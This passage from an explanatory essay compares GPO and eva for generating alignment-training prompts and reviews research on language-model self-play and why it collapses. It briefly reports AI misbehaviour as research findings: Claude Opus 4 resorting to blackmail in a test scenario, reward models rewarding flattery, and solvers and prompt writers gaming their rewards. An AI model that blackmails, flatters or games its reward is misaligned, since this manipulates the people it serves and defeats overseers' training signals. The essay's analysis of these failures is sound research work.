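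Ye and colleagues criticize GPO on this point, because an attacker rewarded only for low scores may produce prompts from which the model can't learn. Their own aim is to find prompts with high regret, meaning the difference between what the best attainable model would score and what the current one does:

$$\text{regret}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^{*}(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big].$$

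Here $\pi^{*}$ is the best attainable model. If no model could score above 0.15 on the prompt with all bad answers, that prompt's regret is about 0.03, and training on it is a waste. If the best model would score 0.9, the regret is 0.78, and the prompt is the most valuable of the three.

$\pi^{*}$ isn't available, so eva uses the best of the current model's own responses in its place. This works for the prompt with mixed answers, because the model produced a good response, but it fails when the model never produces one. The score is then 0.05 whether the prompt is impossible or exposes a serious gap. GPO doesn't distinguish these cases either, since the average reward is 0.12 in both. It targets both kinds of prompt, while eva skips both.

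Eva could miss scenarios like the one in which Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 96 of 100 runs. At that rate, six responses would all be blackmail with probability $0.96^6\approx78\%$. If the reward model gave them similar low scores, eva would usually rate the scenario as having little training value. Yet Anthropic's later work with Sonnet 4 showed that training on responses with better reasoning could largely remove this kind of failure.

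A developer who finds such a prompt should first try to get a good response from somewhere else, such as a person, a stronger model, or the same model with more guidance. If the developer gets one, they can train the model to imitate it or use it as the preferred response in a pair. Ye and colleagues tried a mild version of this by having the model improve its best response to each prompt before training on it. The score on Arena-Hard rose from 60.1% to 61.9%, though they didn't single out prompts on which every response was bad.

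GPO's preference for low scores makes more sense in safety training than elsewhere. The model can decline a plainly harmful request, so a decent response nearly always exists, and a low score rarely means that the task is impossible. A low score is more likely to mean that in mathematics or trip planning. Zheng and colleagues left helpfulness and mathematical reasoning for future work.

Neither method is very good at finding rare failures on ordinary prompts. If a model misbehaves once in 1,000 responses to a prompt, a sample of six responses has about a 0.6% chance of including an example, so the prompt will almost always look safe.

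### When the reward model is wrong

Both methods rely on the reward model being accurate on prompts it wasn't trained on. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that eva may generate prompts unlike those in the reward model's training data, and recommend continuing to train the reward model as the prompts change. They also found that better reward models led to larger gains.

A reward model loses more accuracy on some kinds of unfamiliar data than on others. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes a reward model that picked the better response 72.3% of the time on familiar data. Its accuracy fell to 70.3% when researchers translated the prompts into other languages and to 65.7% when they replaced some words in the responses with random ones. But a translated prompt still asks for the same thing, so the small drop is weak evidence of how the model would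 do on prompts that an attacker has evolved to be strange.

Training against a fixed scorer can also go wrong without any search for new prompts. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained models on scores from a fixed set of criteria and tracked a separate, more trusted score on a different test. In the medical experiment, both scores rose until about step 240, when the trusted score peaked at 31.2%. The trusted score then declined, while the training score kept rising to 72%.

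Choosing prompts by reward can make a bias in the reward model worse. Suppose a reward model gives a flattering reply 0.9 and an honest one 0.4. Because of the 0.5 gap, eva would favor that prompt, generate similar ones from it, and train the model to prefer flattery. GPO's attacker would stop favoring the prompt once the defender had learned to flatter, because the defender's replies would then score high. Neither method would have exposed the problem with GPT-4o if the reward signal it used had favored flattery.

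### The drift toward mathematics and coding

The share of eva's prompts about mathematics and coding grew over successive rounds. Ye and colleagues regard this as a useful curriculum, and the model's MT-bench ratings for coding, mathematics and reasoning gradually improved. But its accuracy on GSM8K was 24.6% before training, 24.6% after the first round of DPO and 24.3% after eva. Scores on their other tests of knowledge and reasoning also barely changed.

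The scoring rule probably causes part of the drift. Answers to a mathematics problem are often plainly right or wrong, which makes the gap between their scores large. Six replies to a question about a difficult friendship may all be reasonable and receive similar scores, even if some would help much more than others.

Small differences of this kind compound. Suppose coding makes up 10% of a collection and has an average gap of 0.4, while everything else has an average gap of 0.1. Ignoring the originals that eva mixes back in, coding's share after one round is

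$$\frac{0.1\times0.4}{0.1\times0.4+0.9\times0.1}\approx31\%.$$

If the gaps stay the same, it reaches 64% after two rounds. But the gap should shrink as the model improves at coding, which would slow the drift.

This may be reasonable, because a training collection needn't match the deployment distribution if the model needs more practice on some topics. In UltraFeedback, the category with the lowest average reward also had the largest gap, so eva was at least favoring an area where the model was weak. But programming is only a small part of consumer ChatGPT use, so a developer who wants a general assistant could set a minimum share for each topic and use eva to select prompts within each topic.

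### Why self-play improves or collapses

GPO and eva are early examples of self-play for language models, in which a model generates the problems that it or a partner model trains on. Later work has tried to keep self-play running for longer, with mixed success.

*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) applied a rule much like GPO's to ordinary instructions. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model wrote prompts and answered them, and was rewarded more for a prompt when its answers scored badly. The prompts became harder over training, but mostly by becoming impossible. For example, after 500 iterations the model wrote a prompt asking how Montessori and traditional classrooms differ. After 1,000, it requested a working submarine that dives to 100 meters on the air in a 12-liter scuba tank, and by 1,500, a new programming language, including a compiler, in under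 1,000 characters.

Some runs ended in what the researchers call "adversarial nonsense". With one reward model, the system learned to answer most requests in Python, even when nobody had asked for code. Kuba and colleagues added a quality score to the rewards for both roles, so that the prompt writer was also rewarded for clear requests and useful answers. They report that training could then continue more or less indefinitely. The final model beat the original in 40.6% of comparisons, close to the 40.9% for a model trained on the existing Alpaca prompts. An even match would give a third wins, a third ties and a third losses. This result comes from one small model and one benchmark.

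*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) reports a similar failure in problem solving. Most existing methods base the problem writer's reward only on how often the solver succeeds, and over time the writer exploits this by producing artificially complicated problems that don't help the solver improve.

Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, argue that developers have focused too much on the reward and too little on which generated tasks enter training. In their experiments, a 4-billion-parameter model wrote short Python programs and then learned to predict what they would print. A filter admitted a program only if it ran successfully and printed the same thing twice. The researchers switched this filter on and off while varying the reward. One reward was based on whether the solver's answer matched the true output. Another ignored the true output and was based on whether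 the answer agreed with the solver's other attempts at the same problem.

Accuracy rose from about 14% to between 67% and 71% with the filter on, even when the solver was rewarded only for agreement. Without the filter, accuracy fell below 1% under every combination of rewards. Solvers rewarded for agreement learned to give the same wrong answer every time, which earned the maximum reward. Solvers rewarded for correct answers failed because many of the programs no longer had one definite output, so the reward provided little useful information.

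Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a small artificial language where every valid program has exactly one output. Without the filter, solvers rewarded for true answers now stayed near their starting accuracy instead of collapsing. The filter therefore matters less when the environment rules out ambiguous tasks.

They also let some of the faulty programs through. When the filter admitted 40% of them, accuracy on the task fell to 0.4%, but the average over a broader mix of tests was still slightly above its starting level, so someone watching only the average would have missed the collapse. Even with a perfect filter, the model eventually stopped improving. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the generated tasks entered the pool, and the researchers suggest periodically adding tasks from outside.

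Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, explain such plateaus by how much a model can learn from its own data. (This is not the Liu who compared measures of prompt complexity.) For each token, they compare $p$, the probability the model gives it just before training on it, with $q$, the probability the model gives it after training on everything. Their estimate is the sum over all tokens of

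$$\log\frac{q}{p}.$$ Easy text is predictable both times and adds little to the sum. Random text is unpredictable both times and also adds little. The sum is large when text starts out surprising and becomes predictable, which is roughly what a useful prompt and its answer should do.

In a small coding experiment, this quantity fluctuated sharply between rounds of self-play instead of rising steadily. Liu and colleagues argue that a closed loop eventually runs out of material and should draw on outside documents related to the model's current failures. Their measure is new and not yet widely tested, and they concede that what a model can learn from a dataset isn't always useful for the task. Still, Pu and colleagues similarly suggest bringing in outside tasks.

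These lessons are hard to apply to alignment because few alignment prompts can be checked by running code. A program can check whether code runs twice with the same result, but not whether a request for advice is sensible or which answer is wise. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, notes that when a language model does the judging, its competence limits the quality of the reward. The quality score that Kuba and colleagues added partly substitutes for a filter, but it came from the original version of the model they were training.

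Researchers have also applied self-play to tool use, which Claude 4's safety prompts largely lacked. *Tool-R0* (2026) trained a task writer and a solver to use tools with no existing data. Progress often stalled when the two reached something like a Nash equilibrium at the edge of their knowledge, so learning can stop in the very state that GPO's theorem guarantees. To keep the task writer from producing the same few tasks, the researchers had to specify details such as the subject area, the number of tools and the form of the interaction.
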